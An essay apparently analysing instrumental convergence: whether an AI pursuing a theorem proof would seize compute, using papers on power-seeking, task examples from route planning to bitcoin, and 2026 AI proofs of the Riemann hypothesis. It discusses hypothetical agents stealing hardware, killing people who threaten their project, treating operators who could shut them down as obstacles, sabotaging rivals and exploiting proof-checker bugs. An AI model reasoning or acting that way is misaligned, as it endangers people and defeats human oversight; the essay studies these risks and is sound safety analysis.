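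A system that can work in space needs Earth less. *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg about spreading life to other galaxies, describes how such a system might begin. Machines would mine Mercury, launch the material into orbit around the Sun and make it into solar collectors, which would power more mining. Under the paper's assumptions, this cycle would dismantle the planet in about 31 years. Mercury is a better place to start than Earth because its gravity is weaker. Lifting all of its matter into space would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about 80 minutes, compared with about a week for Earth.

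People could manage without Mercury, but a complete shell of collectors inside Earth's orbit would block their sunlight. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the system's power by only one part in 2.2 billion. For the agent that considers 50 orders of magnitude equally likely, closing the gap raises the chance of a proof by about 4 in a trillion. It would close the gap if it cared about nothing but a proof, but would leave it open if its goal gave humanity's survival even a hundred-billionth of the value of a proof.

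Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

An agent would have a stronger reason to kill people if they threatened its project than if it only wanted their sunlight. Suppose people had a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping a project that would otherwise have even odds of success. Killing them would then be worth more than a hundred times as much to the agent as the light they use. The small weight that would keep an agent from killing people for their sunlight might therefore not be enough if it also considered them dangerous.

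### Build first or compute now

Even if nobody interferes, the system has to choose between searching for a proof with the computers it has and first using them to help build more. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, solved a version of this problem, half in jest. They asked when someone with a long calculation and a fixed budget should buy a computer, if the computing power available for that money doubles every 18 months. The delay that finishes the job soonest is

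best delay = c × ln(N / c)

where N is the time the job would take on today's machine and c is the doubling time divided by ln 2, or about 26 months. If N is less than 26 months, the buyer should start at once. If N is 41.2 months, the buyer should wait a year and then compute for 26 months, which finishes the job about three months sooner than starting immediately.

The same formula applies to a system that spends all its effort on building hardware until it switches to the search. The result depends on how fast the hardware can grow.

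| Time needed on present hardware | Hardware doubles every 18 months | Hardware doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Start now, finish in 1 month | Start now, finish in 1 month |
| 1 year | Start now, finish in 1 year | Build for 3 months, finish in 4.5 months |
| 1,000 years | Build for 13 years, finish in 15 years | Build for 13 months, finish in 14.5 months |

Premise 5 is therefore true only for jobs that take longer than about 1.4 doubling times. A system that depends on ordinary chip factories has little reason to expand for a problem it could solve in a year. A system with self-copying factories that double every month would expand for almost anything that takes longer than six weeks.

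Nobody can calculate N for a hard theorem in advance, so the system cannot apply the formula directly. But it could search for about 1.4 doubling times first and start building only if that failed. This would delay it by at most that long, and it would solve any problem short enough to finish in that time without expanding. Growth also ends eventually. *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same argument for waiting, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. On Earth, the heat limit would slow a fast-growing system even if its factories still worked.

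Gottbrath and colleagues assume that finishing sooner is better. An agent with no deadline might not mind waiting, and it can get more computation by running the same machines for longer. If someone kept replacing them, today's AI chips could perform about 8 × 10³⁹ operations in the five billion years before the Sun dies, five billion times as many as in one year. A patient agent therefore needs security more than it needs hardware. It could still be harmful, because the operators who can switch it off would be the main obstacle to its goal, and it would still want any extra machines it could get for free.

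An agent in a hurry has less reason to acquire more resources when its job is short. Gallow's example is a superintelligent agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to develop new technology or hoard resources would delay the delivery.

### Better methods, trade and force

A system can speed up a search by improving its method as well as by building more computers. In the earlier example, raising a model's accuracy from 90 to 95 percent per step shortened the search as much as a computer 220 times faster would. Getting the same speedup from hardware takes nearly eight doublings, or about 12 years if hardware speed doubles every 18 months. A system that expects to find such an improvement within a few years should look for it first, which it can do on its existing computers without taking anything from anyone.

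But a better method doesn't necessarily end the demand for hardware. For the agent that considers every order of magnitude equally likely, making the search 220 times faster adds about 5 percentage points to its chance of success, and the next tenfold increase in hardware still adds 2 points. If expanding carries no risk, the agent will pursue both. A better method matters more when expansion is risky. Suppose the system has a 60 percent chance of a proof now and could raise it to 80 percent with better algorithms. Adding stolen hardware would raise it to 95 percent, but a failed theft would end the project. The theft is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 84 percent, compared with two in three in the earlier example without better algorithms.

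The system could also pay for more hardware. If it can prove hard theorems, it has valuable work to sell, and data center owners want customers. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of finding a proof on its present machines. It would have a 14 percent chance with a hundred times more compute, which it could rent, and a 16 percent chance with a thousand times more, which it could get only by force. If a failed seizure would end the project, force is better than renting only if the seizure would succeed more than seven times in eight. When extra compute adds so little, a small risk of failure is enough to make renting the better choice.

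Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent will trade only as long as trade brings it more than force would. It is therefore reasonable to expect cooperation only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Their argument is a reply to J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, who argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation benefits them.

This reply is right about an agent with no other values. Trade can also change the balance of power, since an AI that rents a hundred times more hardware may become capable enough to win a fight it would have lost before. But until machines can run the whole supply chain, attacking the people who operate mines, power stations and chip factories would also cut off the attacker's supply of chips. A system with ordinary ambitions might never reach the point where force is the better choice, but one that aims to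 use the Sun's whole output would have to automate that supply chain first.

### What the theorems prove about resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Minsky's Riemann example at the start of their paper, and their theorems are about acquiring resources. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values of the regions' final states. The theorems concern a region the agent doesn't care about, which might be the one where people live.

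A *cheap lunch* is a plan that returns all the resources it borrows and produces extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than was used to make it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if a cheap lunch in the neglected region is compatible with a best overall strategy, then at least one best strategy takes resources from that region. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, *every* best strategy takes some. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

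In their example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1. It can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit, or use one unit to flip a bit. If the other regions have enough zeros to work on, an agent that gives no weight to the human region burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. An agent that does give it weight sets some of the region's bits to 1 and burns the rest. Either way, the inhabitants lose the pattern they had.

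These results are proved, but only under strong assumptions. The agent knows what every action will do. Only the final state counts, so delay carries no penalty. Other people appear only as a predictable part of the environment. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that results with such specific assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

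The assumptions also leave out the main reason the Riemann system expands. An agent that knows the result of every action already knows which proof to write down, so it doesn't need computers to find it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, and suggest that a future model of limited agents might reveal incentives to acquire computing power and to learn logical truths that are hard to compute. The theorem about every best strategy also applies only if the extra resources make a better result possible, which is premise 2 in another form. The Bit Universe meets that condition as long as there are zeros left to flip, but a search for a single proof may not.

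In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. They define power as the agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Suppose a patient agent can move left into permanent shutdown or right to a place where it can choose between two final states. If the three final states have different rewards, the best one is on the right in two out of three ways of assigning those rewards. With 1,000 final states on the right, the proportion rises to 1,000 out of 1,001. Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for many environments and conclude that most reward functions favor keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

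The paper does not prove that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only offers this as a "conjecture". People who cite the paper as proof that an AI would seize computers are citing that conjecture. The paper's theorem describes the most common result across many possible goals. We know the Riemann system's goal, so we can ask directly whether more hardware helps achieve it.

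### Random goals and real costs

Gallow tested the thesis with randomly selected desires and found no general bias towards acquiring resources. In a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favor either one. He did find a bias towards actions that allow more choices later, but he shows that this bias doesn't always favor safety. An agent may choose to play Russian roulette if it gets another choice each time it survives, because most of its possible plans begin with playing.

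The one-off result is weak because it leaves out why resources are useful, which is what an agent can do with them afterwards. Gallow's stronger point is that acquiring resources takes time. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, he says an agent calculating the digits of pi might not want to stop calculating to repurpose humanity's atoms. The Riemann system could avoid this interruption if it could build with one part of its hardware while it searched with the rest.

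Tarsney defends part of the thesis that Gallow criticizes. He treats a position as more powerful if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra possibilities let the agent do better whatever it wants, it almost certainly chooses the more powerful position. It will even accept a small enough risk to get there.

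Compute is one of Tarsney's examples of a resource that can increase power in this strongest sense. He adds that this involves "quite a bit of idealization", because more of a resource doesn't help with every goal, and most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others. When two options offer different kinds of power, the agent's choice can depend on its goals. Suppose that, with four possible outcomes, one option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise any one outcome's probability to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

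The Riemann system has only one goal, so it would choose whatever most increases the chance of a proof, which might be more hardware, a better algorithm or a guarantee against shutdown. Tarsney's theorem therefore supports the claim that extra compute is attractive if it has no disadvantages, but not the claim that it is worth what the system must give up to get it. He thinks the thesis predicts behavior best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would be attractive given almost any goal. It may predict very little when many strong agents limit one another, as when a system competes with other AIs, companies and governments for its next data center.

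Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often merge: that resources would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent is likely to pursue them, and that it is likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad argues that the theorems establish at most weaker claims.

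He also challenges the method of counting goals. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, so designers could make an agent safe by offering it Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is weak evidence of what real agents want, and the original argument about shutdown is weaker too.

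The Dreamland example is a good reason not to treat a count of possible goals as a forecast. The bank example has less force against the Riemann story itself, because the system in that story has no values that would restrain it. But it does show how much the story depends on premise 1, that the proof is the only final goal. Thorstad thinks real systems are unlikely to be so narrow, partly because language models understand the reasons against pursuing a goal at all costs. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands those reasons, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do with tools and a difficult task.

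### Tasks with an end

Drexler thought people could get the benefits of advanced AI without building an agent with such an open-ended goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposed treating AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A theorem-proving service might receive a statement, a thousand processors and a week. The task would end when it returned a proof or a report on what it had tried. The service would have no reason to expand, because its task would be to do as well as possible with those processors in that week.

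Even if each task is bounded, whatever assigns the tasks can still have an open-ended goal. Suppose a manager program has orders to keep commissioning attempts until one succeeds. It has the same reason to look for more processors as the original Riemann system. Drexler's proposal therefore works only if the decision to add hardware is also limited, or is made by someone who cares about the downsides.

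The other answer is commercial. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that Drexler's model offers an alternative to power-seeking agents but notes possible pressures towards agency. Tarsney expects people to choose to build increasingly agentic systems, because AI that can carry out complex plans by itself could replace human labor and might be enormously valuable.

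Drexler's case is unusually strong for mathematics. A theorem prover needs no access to bank accounts, cloud contracts or factories, and people can check its output without having to trust it. If the service reports that ten times more compute would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a proof, a person can decide whether that is worth the money and electricity. Leaving such decisions to a person takes little effort when they come up once a month, but it is much more work when a company runs thousands of searches that request more machines every few minutes. The company may then let the software place the orders itself.

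## Which real tasks keep rewarding more compute

Software that can order its own machines will keep ordering them only while its task gives it a reason to. A payroll program has no such reason, since a computer a thousand times faster would pay the same people the same wages. A program that competes with other traders to predict share prices may always have one. Five questions help to tell such tasks apart in advance:

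1. Is there a finish that someone can check?
2. Is there a known limit on the compute needed to reach it?
3. Does the error have a floor?
4. Is something other than compute the bottleneck?
5. Does success depend on beating rivals, or does each success create another task?

A checkable endpoint, a known limit, an error floor or another bottleneck suggests a *capped objective*, where compute beyond some finite amount brings no further gain. Rivals or a task that keeps renewing itself suggest an open-ended objective. One of these signs alone rarely settles which kind a task has. For example, each weather forecast has an error floor, but a system that keeps forecasting forever can still gain from more compute without limit.

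### Sorting a list and planning a route

Merge sort, a standard method, sorts a billion names by comparing two at a time, at most 28.9 billion times. No method based on comparisons can guarantee fewer than about 28.5 billion, because each comparison at best halves the number of orders still possible, so even a perfect method would save less than 2 percent. Once a single pass through the list confirms that it is in order, more computing can't improve the result.

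Planning a route is much harder. The *traveling salesman problem* is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a solution that an international team completed in March 2025. The tour takes 178 days on foot, and the team proved that no other order of stops would save even one second of the estimated walking time. The number of possible orders is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, too many to try them all.

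Finding the tour was a small part of the work. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour of receiving the data. A day later he had one of 15,386,177 seconds, which is 0.09 percent shorter. The team then spent about three months proving that this tour was the best possible. They solved an easier version of the problem, in which the traveler can split in half and take two roads at once. The best answer to that version can't be longer than the best real tour, so it sets a lower limit on the real tour's length. They raised this limit by adding rules that every real tour obeys and splitting the problem into 2,121 smaller ones, until it equaled the length of Helsgaun's tour.

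The whole project used roughly 44 years of single-core processor time. An agent asked for a good route could have stopped after a day, while one asked for a proven best route had a reason to continue for months. Neither would have had any use for more compute once it finished.

One exact method for n stops takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, or about 10^24,694 for the Korean tour, a limit too large to help in planning the work. The number of stops is also a poor guide to how much computing a tour needs. An earlier tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments took 97 processor-years and 386,025 subproblems, although it had fewer stops than the Korean tour. The team changed its methods for the Korean tour but says it may also have been lucky. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports an optimal tour of 383 mountains that took a desktop computer 0.88 seconds.

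### Checkers is finished and chess is not

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. They worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward from the opening until every line of play needed for the proof reached a known result. They roughly estimated that the forward search covered 10¹⁴ positions, or one in 5 million of those possible.

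This is a *weak solution*, which provides perfect play from the starting position. A *strong solution* would provide it from every position, including those reached only through poor play, and would take far more work. The project began in 1989 and stopped in 1996 because the rest looked too hard. When it restarted in 2001, computers needed only a month to repeat a calculation that had taken seven years.

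Nobody has solved chess in either sense. Elon Musk predicted in September 2026 that it would be "fully solved one day". Dornbusch (2026) replied in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* that solving a game means proving how it ends with perfect play, which today's very strong chess programs don't do.

Complete tables of perfect chess play exist for positions with up to seven pieces, but a game starts with 32. *Op1*, a February 2026 post by the free chess site Lichess, introduces partial tables for eight pieces. They fill 63 tebibytes but cover only 1.3 percent of the 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions, and Lichess describes complete tables as "not on the horizon". Complete tables may be a little closer now, since the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* describes software for producing them, with single files of up to about 5 terabytes.

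Chess as a whole has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions. If a solver had to examine one in 5 million of them, as in checkers, it would examine about 10³⁸. At 1,000 operations per position, the 50 million AI chips assumed earlier would need about 60 billion years. Computers running at Landauer's limit on all the sunlight that reaches Earth would need less than three weeks, if memory were no obstacle. Another extrapolation from checkers is more hopeful. The number of positions examined in checkers was about the total raised to the two-thirds power, and if chess follows the same rule, the 50 million chips could solve it in about 1,000 years.

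Minsky's perfect chess player is a good example because the task has a definite end and a finite number of positions, yet a system trying to finish it quickly could still use a planet's worth of hardware. A limit on useful compute protects people only if the system reaches that limit before its demand for compute becomes dangerous.

### The digits of pi

Pi has no last digit, so an AI told to calculate as many digits as possible would never finish. In November 2025 the technology site StorageReview calculated 314 trillion digits in 110 days on a single 384-core server. Yee's website for his program *y-cruncher* still listed this as the record in late October 2026.

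Computing more digits may be the real computing task closest to making paperclips, because more compute keeps its value unusually well. The Aperiodical, a mathematics site, notes that the work required by the usual method grows in proportion to n × (log n)³ for n digits. Doubling the record would take about 2.1 times as much work, so the work per digit would rise by only about 6 percent.

In practice, storage, money and patience limit these calculations. Live Science reports that storage now matters as much as processor speed. Yee notes that a long enough calculation would finish sooner if its owner waited for faster hardware before starting. His crude estimate of that length is two to three years, which fits the 26 months that Gottbrath and colleagues' formula gives for hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months.

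Computing more digits of pi stopped being useful long ago, because about 40 are enough to calculate the circumference of the observable universe to within the width of an atom. An AI asked for only as many digits as an engineer could use would finish in a fraction of a second.

### When patients set the pace

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years in the laboratory and six in clinical trials. If unlimited compute cut the laboratory time to zero, the drug would still take six years.

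Trials are slow because they have to collect data from patients, and no computer can work out the result without those data. Suppose 10 percent of people with a disease die within a year, and a drug reduces that to 8 percent. A trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and doctors must follow them all for a year. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many patients.

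Compute can still help companies choose which drugs to test. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so better selection could at most cut the number of trial programs per approved drug from about ten to one.

A bottleneck like this doesn't make a single-minded system harmless, because the system would want more of whatever was scarce. An AI that cared only about finding the cure quickly would want patients, including people who had not agreed to take part. If someone built a simulation of the human body accurate enough to replace trials, the same AI would again want more computing power.

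### Bitcoin, a puzzle that gets harder

Bitcoin mining is the largest existing example of a computing task that no amount of hardware can finish. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users share a public record of payments. Computers called miners add payments to this record in batches called blocks, and they compete for the right to add the next one:

1. A miner puts recent payments into a block and attaches an arbitrary number.
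2. It runs the block through a formula that turns it into a random-looking 256-bit number.
3. If the result is below a set target, the miner publishes the block and collects a reward. Otherwise it changes the arbitrary number and tries again.

The chance of success is the same on every try, however many have failed. The average number of tries per block is 2³² times a figure called the *difficulty*, which the network resets after every 2,016 blocks to keep them about ten minutes apart, as EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Keeps Average Block Time Near 10 Minutes* (2026) explains. At that pace, 2,016 blocks take 14 days, so the rule is

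new difficulty = old difficulty × 14 days / time the last 2,016 blocks took

No single reset can change the difficulty by more than a factor of four.

Bitcoin's mining difficulty fell by 9.13 percent in mid-November 2026, when miners switched off machines as the price slid, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining difficulty falls 9.13% to 134.8 trillion* (2026). The next 2,016 blocks took only about 13 days. As a result, the difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). At that level, each block takes about 6 × 10²³ tries. The rise cut the income from each unit of computing power by 7.08 percent.

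If Bitcoin miners suddenly had ten times as much hardware, blocks would at first arrive every minute. After two difficulty resets, which would take about a week, they would be ten minutes apart again. The asset manager VanEck reports in its *Mid-December 2025 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2025) that the network's computing power has grown about 62 percent a year since 2020. At that rate it grows about elevenfold in five years, and the network still adds one block every ten minutes.

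At the late November difficulty, miners made about 10²¹ tries a second. If their machines average 20 joules per trillion tries, a reasonable assumption for the current mix, the network draws about 21 gigawatts, around two-fifths of the power assumed earlier for all the world's AI chips.

The value of the reward limits this demand. Each block earns its miner 3.125 new bitcoins, plus fees that add less than 1 percent. At $65,000 per bitcoin, close to the price in late 2026, all miners together earn about $29 million a day. The most power they can afford is

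power = daily reward / (24 hours × price of electricity)

At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, this comes to about 24 gigawatts, even if the machines cost nothing. If all the machines became twice as efficient, miners could make twice as many tries for the same money, the difficulty would double, and the network would use as much power as before.

Bitcoin miners cut back when the reward shrinks. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) describes operators scaling back their machines as income fell below costs. By January 2026, Bitcoin's price was down nearly 30 percent from its October peak and computing power was down about 14 percent, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashrate Slides 14% From October Peak* (2026). Mining difficulty reached its low in June, about 20 percent below its record, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a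 Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). Some miners found a better use for their power in AI data centers. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) puts the mining company Hut 8's AI data center contracts at $26.6 billion.

### What rivals do to the demand

The demand for mining hardware comes from competition for a fixed reward. Suppose n equal miners compete for a reward R, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If each spends the amount that gives it the highest expected profit, then

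total spending = R × (n − 1) / n

Two miners together spend the equivalent of half the reward, ten spend 90 percent, and a hundred spend 99 percent. A miner with no rivals could earn the whole reward with one laptop, because the difficulty would fall to match the laptop's computing power.

An agent that wanted every new bitcoin could therefore either keep adding computers or get rid of the other miners. It would need only a little more than half of the network's computing power to shut them out, since it could then ignore their blocks and build a longer record than theirs. Competition can lead a system to seek more compute, but it also gives the system a reason to attack its competitors.

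A task's scoring rules can create this kind of competition. In 2026, CVRPLib, a public library of delivery-route problems, ran a contest that gave teams a point for each day their solution remained the best known. CVRPLib's *Best Known Solution Challenge* gave no credit for matching the leader, so a team had to find a route that was at least slightly shorter to take the lead. The search for better routes continued after the contest ended, and CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) lists five improvements on 25 November alone. Researchers haven't proved that these solutions are optimal, so more computing might still improve them.

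Traders compete in a similar way, because a mispriced stock is worth most to whoever notices it first. If two firms split these profits in proportion to their compute, one that doubles its compute goes from half the profits to two-thirds. When the other firm doubles too, each is back to half but spends twice as much on compute. Traders also compete to send messages faster, but the speed of light limits how far they can go. In 2010 a straighter cable between Chicago and New Jersey cut the round trip for a message to about 13 milliseconds. Microwave links later cut it to less than 9, and the minimum at the speed of light is about 8. Firms close to that limit can still compete by making better predictions, but together they have no reason to spend more than the profits available.

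Cyber defenders have a harder task than traders, since they need to find every serious flaw and an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 100 equally well-hidden flaws, and both sides search in the same way. A defender with r times the attacker's compute finds any particular flaw first with probability r / (r + 1), so the chance of finding all of them first is

(r / (r + 1))¹⁰⁰

The defender almost never succeeds with 10 times the attacker's compute, but succeeds 37 percent of the time with 100 times as much and 90 percent of the time with 1,000 times as much. Whenever the attacker doubles its compute, the defender must double its own to keep the same odds. Real defenders have advantages that this model leaves out, such as access to the source code and the ability to block an attack in several places. They can also prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, and the proof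 remains valid however much compute attackers use.

### Tasks that create more tasks

Such a proof covers only the version of the program that someone checked. Each update brings new code, which may contain new flaws. Many jobs renew themselves in this way, and how much work they create depends on the average number of new tasks that each completed task produces. If that number is r and is below 1, one initial task leads to an average total of

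1 / (1 − r)

tasks. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and every five repairs introduce one new bug, so r is 0.2. The programmers will need about 125 repairs. If r is 0.99, they will need 10,000. If each repair introduces more than one bug on average, the work is likely to grow without end, although every single repair has a clear finish.

Research often has an r above 1, because a good answer raises several new questions. An AI told to answer one question can stop when it has the answer. If it is also told to follow up every question that arises, its objective is open-ended, even though each task ends.

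The table applies the five questions to the main examples.

| Task | Stopping condition | What caps it | What would uncap it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a billion names | The names are in order | About 29 billion comparisons | An endless supply of lists |
| Find the shortest route | A lower limit matches the route's length | The proof that no route is shorter | Stops that keep changing |
| Solve checkers | A proof of the result, found in 2007 | The number of positions | Ever larger boards |
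| Solve chess | A proof of the result | The number of positions, though this cap may be too high to protect anyone | Ever larger boards |
| Calculate digits of pi | None | Storage, money and patience | Free hardware |
| Develop one drug | Regulators approve it | Patients and the length of trials | Simulations that replace trials, combined with a goal of curing every disease |
| Trade shares | None | The profits available | Hardware that costs the trader nothing |
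| Defend a program | A proof that it has no serious flaws | The size of the program | New code and stronger attackers |
| Mine bitcoin | None | The value of the reward | Free or stolen electricity |
| Prove one theorem | A checker accepts the proof | The difficulty of the proof, unknown in advance | A demand for certainty or for more theorems |

### How a few words change the task

An AI told to prove as many theorems as possible is rewarded for each one and never runs out of theorems to prove, whereas an AI told to prove a particular theorem has only one thing to achieve. The proof checker Lean would accept 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on for as long as the computer could print them, so doubling the hardware would double the score. Asking for *interesting* theorems would rule out this trick, but someone would then have to judge which ones are interesting, and their time would become the bottleneck.

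"Be as sure as possible that this theorem is true" brings back the endless checking described earlier, unless checking costs the AI something.

The goal "Prove this theorem before anyone else does" turns the same task into a race. If two teams have equally good methods and a constant chance of success per unit of compute, each team's chance of finishing first equals its share of their combined compute. A team that wants a 90 percent chance of winning needs nine times as much compute as its rival, and a 99 percent chance requires 99 times as much. It could also improve its odds by sabotaging the other team.

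People often say "as fast as possible" or "find every bug" without wanting unlimited effort. A programmer who hears these phrases assumes an ordinary working week and budget. The exact words matter much more if a developer turns them into a score and trains a system to maximize it, because the score contains only what the developer wrote down.

### Deadlines and prices

Almost every task that someone pays for has a limit. A company that needs delivery routes by Monday and will pay $500 for them has no use for routes that take a year to find or cost $1 million. Such limits have stopped real computations. The checkers project paused in 1996 when the remaining work looked too large, and bitcoin miners switch off machines that lose money. On this view, open-ended objectives are mostly of theoretical interest, because nobody commissions one without a budget.

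This is a good description of how people use computers now, but the customer sets the deadline and the budget. They limit the system only if the customer can enforce them or the system has learned to stay within them. Bitcoin's rules allow any amount of computing power, and miners limit how much they use only because they pay for electricity. Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers don't pay for it, so they keep a hijacked machine running even if it uses a dollar's worth of the owner's electricity to earn them one cent.

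Training can leave out the customer's limits in a less obvious way. Suppose developers reward a model for each valid proof and stop every attempt after an hour. A model that aims to finish within an hour and one that uses all the time it can get would behave identically in training and earn the same reward. They would behave differently only if someone later ran them without the time limit. A model might still not learn to use all the time it can get, since it was also trained on much human writing in which people give up on things that aren't worth the effort.

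A customer's limits are also weakest when it has rivals. A company with a firm security budget may raise it when attackers buy more compute, and a government that fears losing a war may set no budget at all. In such cases the customer's objective is open-ended too, and a system that requested more hardware would be doing what the customer wanted.

Developers can penalize compute use in the training reward. For example, they could give one point for a proof and subtract 0.001 points for every thousand tokens. The model would then do best by giving up once another thousand tokens had less than a 0.1 percent chance of leading to a proof, unless it expected better odds later. This teaches the model to use fewer tokens, but only of those the developers count, so it could still use helpers on other computers without losing points.

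## What the AI proofs of 2026 consumed

In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, the task from the thought experiment, and the attempt failed. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model explored 650 unsuccessful ideas and then coordinated about 60 subagents, AI agents that each took on part of the work. It produced 31 million output tokens over two sessions. The work raised the lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

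Anthropic describes this result as an unintended byproduct of the original request. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. An agent that valued only a proof would have had no use for the paper, except perhaps as a way to get more computing time. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

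### Forty-one days in the autumn

Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who examined the August result, worked with Claude on the proof that succeeded. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement and gives a timeline that starts on 6 October with a result OpenAI had just published. It ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of functions related to zeta. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November.

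The OpenAI result was related to a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a version of the hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. There, the question is how closely the number of points on a curve matches an expected value. Stepanov constructs a function that is zero at every point he wants to count, and makes each of those zeros repeat m times. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so

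number of points ≤ D / m

More repetition gives a tighter limit. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, because testing for one involves differentiation. Alpöge compares the difficulty to differentiating whole numbers.

Alpöge says he guided the work to a setting where two quite different ideas might combine. Claude then suggested a long chain of *theta lifts*, constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link would imitate one more repetition. A sum over the numbers up to X would need about √X links, or about 1,000 for a sum up to one million. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

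So the project involved a specialist's work as well as a model's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) summarizes the journalist Konstantin Kakaes's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work and a batch of results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Nobody has separated the two contributions by giving the same model the same compute without Alpöge. His choice of where to look may have saved an enormous amount of searching, or very little.

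### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released only Lean code, with no readable paper. He first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure is about 60,000. Alpöge also guessed that most of the material would turn out to be unnecessary.

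Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any proof of this kind: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean's kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four within about a day. The statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, a bare record of the logical steps. They ran several checkers on that file so that malicious code hidden in the source could not interfere.

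Sutherland recorded that the code had 175,187 modules and that the unpacked export took up 62 gigabytes. Sutherland also recorded that one checker, con-leche, accepted nearly 1.5 million declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about three and a half thread-hours.

Joachim Breitner had only just finished writing it. He explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had begun to wonder whether an AI agent asked for a long proof might look for a bug in the checker instead. He hasn't yet seen an agent try this without being asked to, but AI models were finding real bugs in checkers, and he wanted a checker with a proof of its own correctness.

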